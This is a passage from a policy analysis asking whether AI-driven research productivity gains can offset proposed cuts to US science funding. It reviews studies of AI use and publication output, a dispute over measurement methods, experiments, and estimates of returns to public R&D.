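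The most doubtful assumption is that AI helps every field equally. IFP expects AI to help less in fields that lack the data or instruments it needs, and argues that DOE should keep supporting basic research outside the mission. The White House proposed its deepest DOE science cuts for environmental research, and its plan would also end some of that field's data collection.

### Scientists who use AI publish more

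The largest study of AI and research output, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, covers 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to identify papers that used AI and found about 311,000, less than 1% of the total. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

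A threefold gain would more than cover NSF's requested cut, but AI's own effect is probably much smaller. Scientists with good computers, generous grants and ambitious supervisors are probably more likely both to use AI and to publish a lot. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, and concluded that AI contributes to it, but such comparisons can't account for every difference between people. Most of the AI in their data is also older machine learning, not the language models now in use.

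Across science as a whole, they found that papers using AI covered a range of topics 4.63 per cent narrower than other papers did, and that scientists engaged 22 per cent less with one another's work. They measured the range by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Research with AI tended to cluster where data were already plentiful. A programme that replaced ordinary grants with AI projects might therefore produce more papers on a narrower range of topics.

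In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues instead followed the same authors over time. They searched the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints, papers posted before peer review, for word patterns typical of AI writing. After an author's first AI-assisted paper, output was 36 per cent higher on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science. It was 53 per cent higher on a biology server and 60 per cent higher on a social science server.

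Much of this gain may come from easier writing in English. The increase on the biology server reached 89 per cent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. On arXiv, it was only 24 per cent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. If AI caused that smaller gain, it would offset a budget cut of about 19 per cent.

### A dispute over the size of the gain

In May 2026, the French economists Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet argued in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the method could produce such increases even if AI had no effect. They objected to dating an author's adoption of AI from the first paper that the detector flagged.

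Suppose a researcher writes an average of one paper a month, at random intervals, and a detector flags a fifth of all papers at random. The month before the first flag can't contain a flagged paper, so it averages only 0.8 papers. Later months still average one, so output appears to rise by 25 per cent even though the researcher hasn't changed anything.

They repeated the original analysis with real papers, then replaced the AI detector with rules unrelated to AI. The percentages below are converted from their average estimates.

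| How they dated "adoption" of AI | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| First paper flagged by an AI detector | 43% |
| First abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find" | 45% |
| First paper flagged at random | 35% |
| First paper flagged by the AI detector before ChatGPT existed | 12% |

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepted that the problem was real but said it was too small to explain their result. They identified AI users from papers posted in 2023, then compared those users' output in early 2022 and early 2024. It rose by 17 or 25 per cent, depending on how strict the detector was. The same test on data from before ChatGPT found almost no change. This comparison has no control group, so a general rise in submissions could account for some of the increase. A more cautious comparison, with a control group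 that included future AI users, found an increase of about 7 per cent.

A gain of 7 per cent is about one year's progress at the pace the mission needs. The data end in mid-2024, so they don't cover today's much stronger models. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the increase, since researchers may start using AI when they are already becoming more productive.

*The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the budget dispute. It compared grants held by the same investigators, at NSF and at NIH, and used signs of AI writing in the grant abstracts to measure AI use. At NSF, AI use was not linked to the number of papers a grant produced. At NIH, heavier use was associated with about 5 per cent more papers, but no clear increase in highly cited ones. AI-written text in an abstract is a rough guide to how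 researchers use AI in the laboratory, and the study covers only the first year or two of each grant. Still, it does not support the idea that AI has already helped NSF get more research for its money.

### What experiments show about cause

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on 31,020 preprints posted in early 2024. The researchers emailed AI-generated feedback on about half the papers to their authors and sent the other authors nothing. Authors who received feedback posted 12.55 per cent more revisions in the following month, but revisions were so rare that this meant only one more for every 200 papers. Because the feedback was assigned at random, ambition and funding can't explain the difference, and the experiment is good evidence that the emails caused the extra revisions. It did not measure whether the revised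 papers were better or contained any new discoveries.

Economists and computer scientists have also tested how AI affects programming, another part of research. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) describes three trials by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 professional developers, in which an AI assistant increased the number of completed tasks by about 26 per cent. In another trial, by Becker and colleagues, experienced developers working on software they knew well took 19 per cent longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025. A follow-up in 2026 suggested that newer tools may now speed up such work, but the researchers couldn't reliably estimate by how much.

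A 26 per cent gain in programming productivity would be valuable to a laboratory that spends much of its time on code, but one that spends a fifth of its time programming would finish its work only about 4 per cent faster.

### More papers without more discoveries

Few people would conclude from the number of papers alone that physics and mathematics had already met the target of doubling their productivity. In October 2026, the preprint server arXiv reported that its monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. It limited each submitter to two papers a month because moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education.

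*TRACE* (2026), a guide to using AI in research, describes a similar pattern. After ChatGPT's release, submissions rose by 42 per cent while measured writing quality fell, and AI-associated writing accounted for nearly all of both changes. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing went with a higher chance of publication for papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted ones. Reviewers therefore have more papers to judge and can't rely on polished writing as a quick sign of good research. Research also depends on their unpaid time, which a measure of papers per dollar leaves out.

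Kratsios, who leads the mission across the government, also distrusts these measures. He warned in his report that once anyone can generate plausible research in bulk, researchers will be able to inflate counts of papers and citations. He also wrote that individual gains "do not automatically aggregate into collective progress". That is a sensible reason to develop a better measure for Genesis, but his report repeats the doubling target without offering one.

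AI could also lead scientists to spend less time on each paper. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why. A scientist who spends another month improving a paper gives up a month of work on her next project. If AI lets her do more in that month, she gives up more by delaying, so she has a reason to move on sooner. Faster work could therefore produce more papers that are each less thorough, though the model doesn't show how often scientists move on early for this reason.

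*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) is more reassuring. The study, from November, looked at changes in the language of research papers and concluded that science was still following established trends. This is some evidence that standards have not collapsed, and also that AI has not transformed research, though language is an indirect measure of both.

### Mathematics and the laboratory

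AI has also helped solve major problems, so the arXiv numbers should not be taken to mean that it mainly produces thin papers. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. A LessWrong writer, djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months. The previous record was four in a year. This count has its own weaknesses, but thin papers can't easily inflate it, and on this measure AI has raised the output of mathematics by far more than the mission's target.

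Mathematics suits AI unusually well because checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. Software can check each step of a formal proof, so an AI system can try many approaches and learn quickly which ones fail. Kratsios cites a project to translate the proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, into a form that software can check. More than 20 people had worked on it for 18 months without finishing when a company using AI completed it in three weeks in 2025.

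Many questions in laboratory science require an experiment to settle, and it may take months. Kratsios acknowledged that cells divide on their own schedule and that somebody has to build the hardware. "No amount of intelligence can conjure observations that do not yet exist," he wrote. This is especially true in particle physics, where theorists already have many more theories than experiments can test.

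Robots could remove some of these delays. CSIS described one that ran 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical doctoral student would run in four years. New materials can take around 20 years to go from the laboratory into use, and Kratsios thinks automated experiments could cut that time by a factor of ten. But the robots have to be built first. NSF is investing an initial $380 million in laboratories that scientists can program remotely, equal to almost a tenth of the president's 2027 budget request for the whole agency. So the laboratory sciences may need more public money before they see gains like those in mathematics.

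Some research delays come from administrative work rather than computing or experiments. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth compares AI to extra lanes on a road where a tollbooth is causing the traffic jam. Kratsios wrote that administrative work takes up nearly half of researchers' working hours. If agencies could halve that burden, scientists would have about 50 per cent more time for research, enough to offset a one-third budget cut if time were the only constraint. That would be a cheaper way to raise productivity than building supercomputers, but the administration's proposed political reviews of grants could add to the paperwork.

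### What public research money returns

The value of the research that a cut would end is hard to measure because the benefits arrive so late. *Matt Clancy on Science and the Returns to R&D* (Gerard, 2026) summarises a lecture in which the economist said that technology development starts to bring benefits almost at once, while basic research takes about 20 years to have its greatest economic effect. A basic research grant from 2027 would therefore have its greatest effect around 2047. The mission could meet its 2035 target before most of the harm from the cuts appeared.

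The economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, whose work Gerard cites, estimated the return on all American research and development. They reasoned that if the country stopped this research for a year, it would save that year's spending but permanently lose the growth the research would have produced. Even on conservative assumptions, they found it hard to get an average return below $4 for every dollar spent.

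If that average applied to NSF, each year of the requested $4.8 billion cut would cost the country about $19 billion in future benefits. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because the estimate includes company research and may not reflect the particular grants NSF would cut. An agency that cut carefully would end its least promising projects first. But private funders are unlikely to pay for research whose benefits are 20 years away.

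### When AI could replace funding

The best case for smaller budgets is that AI lets fewer people do the same work. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had 19 per cent fewer scientists on average. If those teams did equivalent work and salaries were their only cost, the saving would almost cover the House committee's 20 per cent cut to NSF. But the teams may have chosen projects that needed fewer people anyway, and computing also costs money. Most of the difference was in junior scientists, who averaged 1.99 per team with AI and 2.89 without, so the saving would come partly from training fewer of the researchers the mission will need later.

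Companies are also paying for some of the AI. By November, they had committed $2.5 billion to Genesis in computing, access to models and other support, according to Wilkinson. This makes AI cheaper for scientists, but they still have to pay for everything else.

Suppose an agency has $100 million, and each result needs $1 million of measurements and $1 million of analysis, so it gets 50 results. If AI cuts the cost of each analysis to $100,000, the same budget produces about 91. But if the agency's budget is also cut by 55 per cent, it gets only about 41, fewer than it had before AI. Even free analysis would raise that only to 45, because the agency would still have to pay for the measurements.

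AI also increases the amount of research lost with each cut. Taking $10 million from this agency would have meant five fewer results before AI, but would mean nine fewer afterwards. A government that wanted exactly 50 results could reasonably keep the savings, but one that wanted as much useful research as possible would have more reason to spend, at least until it ran out of good projects.

Economists seem to have used AI partly to take on more work. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, compared papers by the same economists in a sample of 7,243 working papers, 468 of which disclosed using AI. Those 468 credited an average of 0.548 more research assistants than the others, which had a mean of 0.83, and were about a tenth longer. The whole difference in assistants came from papers that used AI for tasks such as coding and data analysis, rather than only for writing.

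Fourie's explanation is that researchers attempt more analyses when each one takes less time. If AI halves the hours needed for each analysis but a team runs three times as many, its assistants work 50 per cent more hours in total. The study can't prove that this happened, because economists chose whether to disclose AI use, and those who keep careful records may mention both their software and their assistants. Fourie also cites research by Jiang and Wang, who found that AI narrowed the productivity gap between economists with and without assistants. AI may therefore substitute for assistants a researcher can't afford, while creating more work for teams that already have them.

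Gil's account of Genesis also suggests that AI increases the need for other spending. He told Wilkinson that getting existing datasets ready for AI still required "a huge amount of effort". The mission also aims to produce more science, rather than the same amount for less money. If NSF's budget fell by 55 per cent, doubling the output of the research it funds would require productivity to rise 4.4-fold, or by 16 per cent a year for ten years.
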